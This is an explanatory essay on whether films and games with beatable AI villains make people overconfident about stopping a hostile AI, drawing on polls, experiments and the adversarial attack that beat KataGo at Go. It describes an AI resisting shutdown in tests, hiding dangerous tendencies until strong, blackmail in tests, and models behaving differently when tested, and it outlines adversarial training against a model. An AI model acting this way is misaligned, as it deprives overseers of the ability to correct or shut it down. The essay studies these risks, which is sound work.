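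Many participants thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response "might be nearly impossible", because the AI had already spread so far. Smith and colleagues had built that spread into the scenario, deliberately emphasising loss of control because they considered it a potentially very large risk worth exploring. The players' pessimism shows how experienced people judged a crisis that was already out of control when they learned its cause, but not how likely such a crisis is or whether people could stop one earlier.

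The players still saw value in preparing. They asked for backup systems for essential services, communications that a rogue AI couldn't compromise, and a way to talk privately with China about such a threat before it appeared. They also wanted a plan for finding infected machines and shutting them down, which they said the United States didn't have.

Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again and may give the players some of the capabilities they lacked, such as a quick way to identify the attacker, to see which would help most. This gives the planners something like a retry, but only before a real crisis begins.

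## The argument that beatable villains mislead

Few people will ever take part in a crisis exercise about AI, but many have played *Portal* or watched a *Terminator* film. Several writers on AI risk worry about what audiences pick up from such stories. We can put their worry as an argument with four premises:

1. Many people know hostile AI mainly from fiction and games.
2. In fiction and games, people usually beat the hostile AI, because stories and games work better that way.
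3. Audiences carry this pattern into their beliefs about real AI.
4. The belief they end up with, that people could confront a dangerous AI and beat it, is false or dangerous.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, given that the earlier ones are true, would be about 41% sure of all four.

The belief that people can beat a hostile AI could be dangerous even if it is true. People might have a decent chance of winning, but be so confident that they don't try to prevent the fight. It would still be worth preventing, just as a family should fix faulty wiring even if they would probably escape a house fire.

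The best-known writers who make this argument, Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, were discussing fiction in general, mostly films and novels, so applying it to games is an inference.

### Where people meet hostile AI

Many people use chatbots, but hardly anyone has faced an AI that was trying to defeat them, so their picture of one must come from elsewhere. In a German survey, 76% of people aged 16 and over named the Terminator when asked which AI machines they knew from films, books or comics, according to Futures Garden's *AI and science fiction*. The question was about fiction, so the answers don't show how much people rely on the Terminator when they think about real AI. Hermann's *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024) argues that archetypes from popular culture shape how people generally see AI, but it is an opinion piece.

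Designers make most games winnable so that people will keep playing, and filmmakers often choose happy endings to please a large audience. Jason Boyd's *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom* counts the outcomes of 157 films, and Fictionphile's estimate of one doom in nine is based on that count. People avert the threat in 81 of the films, AI wins in 20, and the other 56 have no catastrophe of this kind. In the 101 films that remain without those 56, people stop the machine about 80% of the time.

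The count is rough, because Boyd also describes his dataset as 61 films and treats the first *Terminator* as a threat averted, "sort of", although its nuclear war is still to come. He calls AI films "warnings built around wish fulfillment", because they show a machine that could end everything and then a brave person stopping it.

### Good-story bias and fictional evidence

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) surveys disasters that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently ruin its potential. Bostrom argues that if television, films and novels shape readers' sense of which futures are realistic, readers should suspect themselves of good-story bias, because futures that make good stories will feel familiar and therefore likely.

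His example is a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. He thinks such an extinction may be much more probable than heroes repelling an invasion of monsters or robot warriors, but few people would enjoy watching a film about it. He suggests correcting for the bias by giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

Bostrom only supposes that fiction has this effect. He describes the research on how people misjudge risk as ambiguous. About three quarters of motorists think they drive more safely than the typical driver, but he also cites a study whose data fit the view that the public estimates risks rationally. He adds that even firm evidence about personal risks might not apply to the end of humanity. He gives readers a reason to distrust their intuitions, but he does not establish what audiences believe.

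Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, describes a related mistake that he calls generalizing from fictional evidence. For example, someone objects to a proposal to build a very smart AI because doing so led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. The person knows the war never happened but still treats it as historical evidence.

Yudkowsky thinks correcting for happy endings wouldn't fix this, because a story isn't meant as a forecast. A forecaster can give one outcome a 60% chance and another 40%, but a storyteller has to pick one. He also thinks a famous story can keep people from asking better questions. People who start from *The Matrix* tend to ask who would win a war between humans and machines, and may never ask whether a superintelligence would need to fight one.

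At least one writer has openly drawn the comforting lesson. After describing how people defeat the AI in *T.I.M.* and *Atlas*, an article in Verdict suggests that believing in the films' message may allow us to embrace AI fully, since humanity can prevail if anything goes wrong. In *T.I.M.*, the heroine stops a violent robot by saying a safe phrase. The phrase works because the scriptwriters decided it would, so the scene isn't evidence of whether a real robot would obey one. This is only one article, so it doesn't show how many viewers reason this way.

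### Strength and intelligence

The Terminator is strong, armoured, relentless and nearly indestructible. According to Armstrong (2014), in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, it lacks extreme intelligence, the one trait that people need to worry about in a real AI. He compares humans with chimpanzees, whose brains aren't much smaller than ours. There are a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, with simple wooden tools, and billions of humans, with industry and spacecraft. The survival of many species now depends on what humans decide.

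A very intelligent AI might never give people a chance to fight it. Armstrong points out that it could copy itself many times and gain power by playing the stock market, giving advice or hacking computers. While it was still weak, it would have a reason to hide any dangerous tendencies, since it couldn't achieve its goals if people turned it off. He thinks all this is probable enough to take seriously, though not certain.

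In a passage from his book quoted in Goodreads' *Smarter Than Us Quotes*, Armstrong suggests that the Terminator frightens us because it resembles the lions, tigers and bears that our ancestors feared. A game boss resembles them too, since the player can see it coming, run from it and hit it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use chess to explain what the picture of a beatable villain leaves out. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine playing the former world champion Magnus Carlsen. If Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, a sensible opponent looks at the board again to find out what she has missed.

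They define Alice as "instrumentally efficient" relative to Bob, in some domain, if Bob can't predict any of the ways in which Alice is failing to get what she wants. Alice may still make mistakes, but Bob can't tell which of her moves they are. By this definition, a boss with a weak point is never efficient relative to a player who has found it. For example, a player who has worked out that GLaDOS will fire another rocket knows exactly how she will fail. If Carlsen makes an odd-looking move in chess, the same player would be foolish to assume it is a mistake.

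Yudkowsky and Soares think film villains fail this test too. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, the supposedly brilliant AI Ultron tries to exterminate life by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it like a meteor. People can defeat his robot guards by punching them. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether Ultron had better options, and it listed several, including an engineered virus.

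The chess comparison applies only when the gap in ability is large. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that an opponent only moderately better than us at chess will sometimes make moves that we correctly recognise as blunders. A person who expects to outwit a weak misaligned system may therefore be right, and may be mistaken only in expecting to outwit a superintelligence too.

Stories can also mislead people about when to act. Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August, so the danger in the film begins at a definite moment. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told National Geographic that AI's abilities develop so unevenly that there may never be a moment when it crosses the threshold to human-like intelligence. People who wait for such a moment before acting could wait too long.

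### What games might add

Viewers of *The Final Reckoning* watch Tom Cruise's character defeat the Entity, but players of *Portal* have to defeat GLaDOS themselves, perhaps after several failures, and the game rewards them for it. If fiction does make people overconfident about AI, games might do so more effectively than films, because players remember the victory as something they did.

The chance to retry may be the most misleading feature of beatable villains. Players beat bosses by trial and error, but Bostrom argues that people can't manage threats to humanity's survival this way, because nobody would get to learn from the error. A habit that works in nearly every game would then fail against the most serious threats.

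This is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. Reloading a saved game is so obviously unlike real life that it may remind players the game isn't real. A player who has died thirty times may remember how frightening the boss was more vividly than the final win. People also often learn narrow skills, so someone who has mastered redirecting rockets through portals may have learned only that skill and nothing about computers.

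Researchers could test the hypothesis by having some people play the GLaDOS fight and others watch a recording of it, then asking both groups how a conflict with a real hostile AI would go. If playing has an effect beyond that of watching, the players should be more confident than the viewers that people would win.

### Audiences know the rules

Most viewers know that the hero of an action film will probably survive, and most players know that somebody designed the boss to lose. *Skyrim* players don't come away thinking they could kill a large animal with a sword, so it's fair to ask why they would be more naive about computers.

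Similarly, Hermann (2021) says in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* that science fiction is drama for a human audience, not a forecast or a technology assessment, and that writers often make AI human-like or autonomous so that the drama works. TU Wien's *Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a film about a man who overcomes his prejudice against robot slaves. The robots stand for underprivileged people, so the film isn't about robots. On this view, problems arise only when viewers forget to read such films as metaphors.

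Knowing that a story is invented protects people from believing that it happened, but it may not stop the story from being the first thing they think of. That is enough for the mistake Yudkowsky describes. A *Skyrim* player can also correct the game's picture of bears with what she knows from seeing real ones, at least on television, but she has no footage of a superintelligence with which to correct a game's picture of hostile AI. TU Wien also accepts that films feed the hopes and fears they express, even though viewers ought to read them metaphorically.

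Still, this reply only explains how people who know the rules could be misled anyway. Whether they are is a matter for experiments.

### The *Terminator* as an introduction

Matt Yglesias, who writes Slow Boring, thinks people who worry about AI should stop complaining about the *Terminator* films and use them to explain their concerns. He had met a student who wanted to work on AI safety and was frustrated that most of his classmates at a top school had never thought about it. Most people won't read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Yglesias admits he only skimmed, but they like talking about films. He imagines somebody at a party asking a safety researcher whether the job is about the *Terminator*. The researcher answers "Basically!" and then explains that the worry is Skynet deciding that humanity is a threat, not armed androids.

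Yglesias was building on an essay by the pseudonymous writer skluug, who defends the films' account of the danger. Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat. It doesn't hate them, though critics often complain that killer machines in films do, whereas a real AI would harm people only because they were in its way.

*Terminator 2* fits poorly with the claim that films teach people to trust an off switch, because its nuclear war begins when people try to shut the AI down. The director, James Cameron, regards the Terminator films as a warning. *AI might be watching you* (Coyle and Bahr, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen".

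Other people think the comparison does more harm than good. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom skluug quotes, says it has damaged work on AI risk because people who picture robots with guns and a time traveller find the whole subject ridiculous. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Robopocalypse*, a commentary about a planned film, for example, says machines are no more likely to menace us than vampires are. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) reports that critics often attack film plots instead of researchers' arguments, and that some have even attributed those plots to researchers who reject them.

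Both sides in this dispute can accept that the films mislead people about their chances against a hostile AI. Skluug concedes that the war in *Terminator* is a broadly fair fight, probably because there would be no film if the humans stood no chance. The danger from a real superintelligent AI would be "worse than Terminator". A film could therefore persuade someone to take hostile AI seriously but leave them too hopeful about beating it. Yglesias corrects the second impression by explaining that blowing up a laboratory wouldn't work, but most people who watch *Terminator 2* don't get that explanation.

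### Hope and fatalism

If writers and designers accepted the argument and let the machine win every time, audiences might decide that nothing can be done. People who think that have little reason to support safety research, regulation or any other response. Stories in which resistance succeeds could be more useful, even if they make success look too easy.

The history of asteroid defence offers some support. Skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes how efforts to prepare for asteroids gained support from both American parties after a comet hit Jupiter and the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew public attention. The heroes of *Armageddon* blow up the asteroid just in time, but nobody seems to have concluded from this that governments could stop looking for asteroids.

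It's hard to say how much the films contributed, because people had also just seen a real comet hit a planet. Ord isn't optimistic about repeating this success with other risks. An asteroid is also easier to defend against than a superintelligence, because it can't notice the people tracking it and change course.

In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), the political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris studied dystopian fiction, such as *The Hunger Games*, in which citizens rebel against an unjust government. In three experiments, they randomly assigned 272 adults and more than 700 college-age people to different groups, as they explain in Good Authority. People who had read or watched dystopian fiction were more willing to justify radical political action against injustice, especially violent action. Equally violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films had no such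 effect, according to Critical Flame's *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism*, so the violence alone can't explain the result.

These results make it more plausible that stories of resistance can increase people's readiness to resist. But the experiments measured what people were willing to justify, not what they did, and the enemy was a human government. Showing that hopeless stories make people fatalistic would require comparing people who saw the rebels win with people who saw them lose. The results also suggest that fiction can affect audiences after it ends. If a short excerpt from a novel can change people's judgements about political violence, a long game might change what they expect from AI.

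Writers also have options besides victory in a final battle and certain doom. Aloy, for example, stops HADES before it can wake the swarm. A story could end happily because its heroes notice a flaw during testing, or persuade rival governments to stop building a dangerous system. The worry about fatalism is a good reason to tell hopeful stories, but not a reason to prefer those in which people defeat the AI by force.

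### Stories that exaggerate the danger

A war against robots is an exciting story whoever wins. If good-story bias makes people overestimate the heroes' chance of winning, it should also make them overestimate the chance that the war would happen. In that case, AI villains may have made the public too frightened of AI rather than too relaxed about it.

Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, goes much further, arguing that the fear of superintelligent machines comes from reading fiction literally. In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that we should expect thinking machines to take control eventually, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). But *Erewhon* is a satire, in which people are so afraid of evolving machines that they destroy 271 years' worth of inventions, after arguing for years about whether to spare a device for wringing out laundry. Butler later explained that he had been illustrating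 the misuse of an analogy. Heffernan thinks the AI industry is still making Turing's mistake, and that fear of rogue machines distracts people from the damage the industry does to society and the environment.

Heffernan is right that a novel can't serve as evidence for a prediction, but taking a prediction from a novel doesn't make it false. Turing also thought that machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and we can judge those reasons independently of *Erewhon*. Skluug reverses Heffernan's account of where the fear comes from, and says people write stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really happen.

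Bostrom's advice is a reason to doubt robot wars, which are the kind of dramatic hypothesis he wants us to trust less, but it doesn't apply in the same way to a quick or quiet disaster that would make a poor film. He expected the correction to shift probability towards risks that are harder to turn into a story, and possibly to raise the total risk.

Stories could also inflate both people's fear that an AI will turn on them and their confidence that they would beat it. The chance that people lose to a hostile AI is the chance that an AI turns on them multiplied by the chance that they lose if it does. The table uses invented numbers to compare someone who has thought carefully about AI with someone who has picked up from films and games that machines often rebel and usually lose.

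| | Careful estimate | Estimate shaped by stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI turns on people | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that people lose if it does | 90% | 30% |
| Overall chance of losing | 9% | 9% |
| Overall chance if prevention makes a conflict 5 points less likely | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Overall chance if better weapons make a loss 10 points less likely | 8% | 6% |

Both people think there is a 9% chance of losing to an AI, so their answers would match in a survey that covered only the overall danger. But the careful person would spend money on prevention, and the other would buy weapons.

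## Whether stories and games shape what people believe about AI

We can't infer what audiences believe from the plots of films and games. To show that beatable AI villains make people overconfident, researchers would have to compare people who have played such games or watched such films with similar people who haven't, and find that the first group thinks a real AI would be easier to stop.

Researchers have run related experiments using an online fantasy game, stories about rebellion and written warnings about AI. None of these compared people who had seen an AI villain lose with people who hadn't. Many polls measure how worried people are about AI, but not what caused the worry.

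Surveying people who have finished *Portal* and people who haven't wouldn't be enough to show whether the game affects beliefs about AI, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of likely voters in the United States, 65% of women and 47% of men are more concerned than excited about AI. The share is 73% among voters aged 65 and over and 41% among those under 35. If *Portal*'s players are mostly young men, they would seem less worried about AI than non-players even if the game had no effect on them.

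The age gap can reverse when a survey asks a different question. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing at random who plays.

### What people say about AI

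In late October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely various predictions about AI were to come true at some point. Of those surveyed, 53% thought it very or somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity", and 47% thought it unlikely. A larger share, 63%, thought AI was likely to become so advanced that "humans won't be able to control it anymore".

People who had learned from films that the heroes always win would presumably have given more cheerful answers. But the answers don't seem to reflect settled beliefs. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". Since 61% and 63% add up to 124%, at least 24% must have thought it likely both that AI would become too advanced to control and that it would never become smarter than people. By the same arithmetic, at least 14% thought it likely both that AI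 would destroy humanity and that it would never surpass human intelligence. These combinations are possible, since a virus can kill people without being intelligent, but many respondents probably judged each prediction separately and didn't consider how they fitted together.

The results also depend on the question. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, cites a March 2025 YouGov poll. In that poll, 37% of American adults were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 41% were concerned that it would end the human race.

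It would be odd if more people expected AI to destroy humanity than were concerned about it. Opinion may have changed between March and October, but the answer options probably affected the results too. The published results of the October question include no "not sure" answers, so people without an opinion seem to have had to choose a side. "Somewhat likely" is an easy choice for someone who has seen the *Terminator* films and never thought much about it.

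### Fear and confidence

Widespread fear of AI is still hard to reconcile with the claim that audiences have learned that AI is beatable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI will turn on people and destroy humanity. They must then think that humanity's chance of losing to a hostile AI is at least 60%, and higher if they aren't certain that an AI will turn hostile. Someone who thinks a hostile AI will probably destroy humanity therefore can't consistently think that people would probably beat it.

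However, this argument applies only to people who had a hostile AI in mind. AI could also destroy humanity if governments used it to fight a war or terrorists used it to design a disease. Someone who fears those disasters might still be sure that engineers could unplug a hostile AI. It also doesn't apply to the 47% who thought destruction unlikely, some of whom may have thought so because they expected somebody to shut the AI down.

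Milder fears about AI are even easier to combine with confidence that people can control it. For example, a worker can lose a job to a program that the employer could switch off at any time. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 69% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, and 58% expected a negative effect on jobs.

A poll also can't show what people would have believed without the stories. The share who expect AI to destroy humanity, now 53%, might have been 65% if nobody had ever seen a film in which people beat the machine, or only 30% if nobody had seen a film about hostile AI at all. Films could therefore have made people much more confident of winning and still have left most of them afraid.

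### What polls reveal about the off switch

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed that "there should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." 86% agreed, 6% disagreed and the rest weren't sure (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

The institute interprets this to mean that voters want the most powerful systems built only if people can shut them down. The statement is weaker than that, and it doesn't address whether a switch would work. A voter might agree because a switch seems easy to build, or because it is frightening that nobody has built one. In the same poll, 84% agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. At least 70% must have agreed with both statements, so most of these voters wanted an off switch and thought people might lose control.

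People also readily agree with a guarantee that seems to have no drawbacks. For most of its policy questions, the AI Policy Institute made voters choose between two options and gave them the strongest objection to each, but it asked about the off switch without mentioning any drawback or describing the switch. Its report notes that the term could mean restricting access to the chips that AI needs, withdrawing a system from its users, or cutting the power to a data centre. Some voters may have imagined something like Bowman disconnecting HAL.

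Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, came closer to asking whether AI can resist. A polling firm asked 2,000 American adults when AI would be able to do various things, with answers ranging from "already can" to "never". Fewer than half correctly judged AI's ability to act to prevent its own shutdown, which AI systems have already done in controlled tests.

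This doesn't necessarily show the false confidence that critics of beatable villains worry about, because the wrong answers included "within 2-3 years" and "not sure". Someone who expects AI to start resisting shutdown in 2027 doesn't expect to rely on an off switch for long. A person could also know that AI systems have tried to prevent a shutdown and still expect such attempts to fail.

The firm sorted people by how many of the 16 questions about AI's abilities they answered correctly. Among those with high scores, 77% thought the risk of AI "becoming impossible to control" was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of those with low scores. The questions about deception and shutdown counted towards the score, which gave an advantage to people who already thought AI was dangerous, so the gap may not mean that people lose false confidence as they learn about AI. Before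 they judged the risks, respondents had also read a description of superhuman AI that included the ability to "outmaneuver human organizations", which may have made the loss of control seem more plausible.

### Experts who would just turn it off

Some people who work on AI also believe it can always be turned off. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academic researchers, and found that 35% agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

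On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71 and AI safety researchers 1.29. The safety researchers were only about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, but an average that low means most of them strongly disagreed.

Participants who were familiar with safety research were also less likely to believe that we can always turn AIs off. Field asked participants how well they knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Only about a quarter of the sample knew the term that well, so the 15% is about four people. We also can't tell whether reading about safety caused their doubts or whether they read about it because they already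 had them.

About a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, so the 35% may not hold for AI experts in general. The statement also includes the word "always", so someone could disagree with it and still expect to switch off nearly every AI that misbehaved.

These answers suggest a simpler explanation for trust in the off switch. Experts have watched films too, but like nearly everyone else, they have also spent years using computers that stop when somebody turns them off. A person who had never heard of HAL or GLaDOS could easily assume that a dangerous AI would stop in the same way. If most people's confidence comes from this experience, making every AI villain in games unbeatable would barely reduce it.

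Asked about the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one expert did blame films, describing an AI that becomes conscious and tries to eliminate humans "like many movies". The expert did not blame films for the belief that people would win. Field suggests that public discussion often presents cartoonish versions of safety concerns, such as *The Terminator*, and that this may help explain why some experts are sceptical. Kelsey Piper makes a similar complaint, that the films make the subject look ridiculous. Field's point would apply whether the humans or the AI won at the end of the film.

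### Experiments with games and stories

Cultivation theory is the idea that media gradually change how people see the world. Researchers developed it to study television, and suggested that people who watch a lot of violence come to think the real world is more violent than it is. Dmitri Williams (2006) tested the idea in *Virtual Cultivation* with a controlled experiment in which people spent a month playing *Asheron's Call 2*, an online fantasy game with a lot of fighting. They came to see some real-world dangers that corresponded to events in the game as more likely, but their views of other crimes didn't change.

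This is useful evidence about games because the participants played for weeks and the game was fiction. It makes it harder to argue that players keep a fantasy world completely separate from the real one. But people can picture an ordinary crime without a game, and a fantasy robbery is similar to a real one. Players would have to generalize further to get from redirecting GLaDOS's rockets to predicting what people could do about a misaligned AI.

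Williams also measured how common people thought dangers were, not how well they expected to cope with them. Players of an online fantasy game win many fights, yet those in the study came to see the world as more dangerous. If AI villains had a similar effect, players would become more likely to expect an AI to turn on people, but they might or might not become more confident of beating it.

The experiments on dystopian fiction by Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, mentioned earlier, studied something closer to readiness to fight. In the first experiment, some people read an excerpt from *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film, others did the same with *Divergent*, a similar series, and a control group got no story. People given the dystopian fiction were about eight percentage points more likely than the control group to say that radical acts such as violent protest and armed rebellion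 could be justified.

Eight points is a substantial effect for one short session. But thinking that a rebellion is justified is different from thinking it will succeed. Someone could finish *The Hunger Games* more willing to resist a tyrant but no more hopeful about the result. Readers also know that rebels have overthrown some human governments. They have no such history for AI, so a story about AI might influence them more, or they might treat the whole subject as fantasy.

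Neither experiment isolates the ending, which is the part that matters most for beatable villains, because neither compared two endings of the same story.

### One session of reading about AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether reading can change people's views of AI itself. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects those views. They randomly assigned Americans with no background in computer science to read seven or eight pages of articles. Their analysis covers the 815 people who passed a comprehension test.

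Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Each topic had one version with human-like wording and one without. A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet, which contained a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and a report on tests in which an AI system used blackmail.

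The Doomsday readers changed some of their views. On a five-point scale, their view of AI's effect on society became 0.40 points less positive, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which here measure how many times better the data fit a real change than no change. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for views of AI's effect on society and about 37 for confidence in safety testing.

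The result for loss of control was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 0.68. This may be because people answered different questions before and after reading. Before, they judged fairly mild statements, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions. Afterwards, they judged stronger ones, including that once AI systems are advanced enough, "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". People in every group agreed less with the later statements, presumably because they were harder to accept. The table shows the average agreement.

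| What people read | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday articles | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |
| Language models, human-like wording | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |

All five groups started at nearly the same level, but the Doomsday readers ended highest. Their agreement fell about 0.2 points less than among people who read about language models, and almost 0.6 points less than among people who read about recommendation systems. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the 0.2-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance, and the larger gap is about six. Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the Doomsday group, but the comparison between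 groups suggests that the Doomsday articles made people more worried about losing control.

We can't tell from these averages how many people doubted that AI could be turned off, because Hou and colleagues combined that answer with two others. The Doomsday readers also answered immediately after reading three warnings in a row, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

The human-like wording made little difference. When Hou and colleagues combined both topics, the results on loss of control were about seven times more likely if the wording had no effect than if it had one. This is weak evidence that giving an AI villain a voice and a personality doesn't by itself change what people think of real AI. The evidence is weak because a model that "thinks" in a technical article is much less vivid than GLaDOS, who insults the player for hours.

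The Doomsday result shows that people's views of AI can shift in less than an hour, which makes it more plausible that a long game could shift them too. But people read a newspaper to find out what is happening, so a report that Hinton is worried gives them a reason to update their beliefs, while HADES attacking Meridian does not.

Experts may also be harder to persuade than the public. Field randomly gave AI experts one of four readings. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

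### How to test the claim about villains

An experiment that randomly assigned people to one of four versions of a short game could distinguish between most of the possible explanations.

| Version | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A hostile AI | The player eventually wins |
| B | The same AI | The AI wins, whatever the player does |
| C | A dragon with the same moves | The player eventually wins |
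| D | None, only puzzles | The player solves them |

If players of version A were more confident about real AI than players of version B, the ending would have made a difference. Version C is included because winning any game might put people in a hopeful mood. If beating a dragon made people just as confident about AI as beating a computer did, the effect wouldn't depend on the opponent being an AI. Version D would show whether B's players had become gloomier than usual or A's players more hopeful.

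Afterwards, researchers would need to ask separately about the chance of a conflict and the chance of winning it, which existing polls don't do. They could ask, "Suppose a real AI system stopped obeying its developers and tried to avoid being shut down. How likely is it that people would regain control?" and, in another question, how likely such an event is. They should ask both again a month later, since a belief that fades within a day would hardly affect how anyone votes or what they demand from AI companies.

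The experiment would also have to be large. The table shows roughly how many players each version would need for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming half the players of version B think people would regain control.

| Share of version A's players who think people would regain control | Difference | People needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 points | 90 |
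| 58% | 8 points | 600 |
| 55% | 5 points | 1,600 |
| 52% | 2 points | 9,800 |

With 100 people playing each version, researchers would probably miss an effect as large as the one Jones and Paris found, so a small experiment that found no difference would be poor evidence that games are harmless. Even a two-point effect might matter if millions of people play the game, or if the effect grows with each villain they defeat.

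Researchers could recruit fewer people by asking the same questions before and after the game and measuring how each person's answers changed. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, people's views of AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 with their own views about four months earlier. With a correlation that strong, an experiment might need only about 60% as many people. But asking people about hostile AI just before they play a game about it reveals the purpose of the study. Researchers could ask several weeks earlier and hide the questions among others about asteroids and epidemics.

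A harder problem is that most adults already know stories about hostile machines, as the German survey about the Terminator suggests. Most players of version D would know them too, so the experiment could measure only the effect of one more villain. If decades of films have already made people as confident as stories can make them, another victory might have no effect. Version B would then be more informative, because an AI that wins would be new to many players and could still lower their confidence.

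## Whether a real misaligned AI could be confronted and defeated

An experiment on players could show that beatable villains make people more confident, but whether that confidence is misplaced depends on what real AI systems are like. Someone who had learned from games and films how to beat a hostile AI would look for its weak point, try to switch it off or gather allies for a final battle. People have found weak points in real AI systems, and companies can still switch off the systems they run in their own data centres. The same methods might not work against a superintelligence that had copied itself around the world.

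### A weak point in a superhuman Go program

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best programs play it far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, in almost every game (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. Go programs usually improve by playing against themselves. The adversary instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could consult the copy's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

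A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while behind on points, and won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. Wang and colleagues then restricted when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found a flaw that was much harder to fix. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the capture.

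KataGo chooses a move by exploring positions that could follow. When it explored 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo explored 10 million positions per move, which would take a good home computer over an hour, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it.

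One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat virtually anyone.

These games closely resemble a boss fight. KataGo has a built-in vulnerability, doesn't detect the attack as it develops, and makes the same mistake in the next game. The games also show a limit to Yudkowsky and Soares's chess comparison. KataGo is much better than Pelrine at Go, but Pelrine can predict exactly how it will fail, so a system can be superhuman at a task and still make mistakes that a person can predict.

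But the researchers had advantages that people facing a hostile AI might lack. They had a copy of their opponent to practise on, and KataGo didn't learn from its defeats. Losing a practice game did no harm, and they trained the adversary for the equivalent of 2,223 days on one powerful chip, so they had even more retries than a player does. The rules of Go also made capturing a ring of stones decisive. Tricking an AI that controls a power grid into a mistake wouldn't necessarily stop it, and the mistake could hurt people.

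The developers of a real AI system do have a copy of it, so they can attack it in a sealed test before anyone depends on it. They might also practise on one system and use what they learn against another. Without further training, the adversary that beat KataGo won 6.1% of its games against a second superhuman Go program and 3.5% against a third, and people have used the ring trick against several more. KataGo couldn't tell a test from a real game, but *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI models may behave differently when developers are testing them.

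### Attempts to repair the flaw

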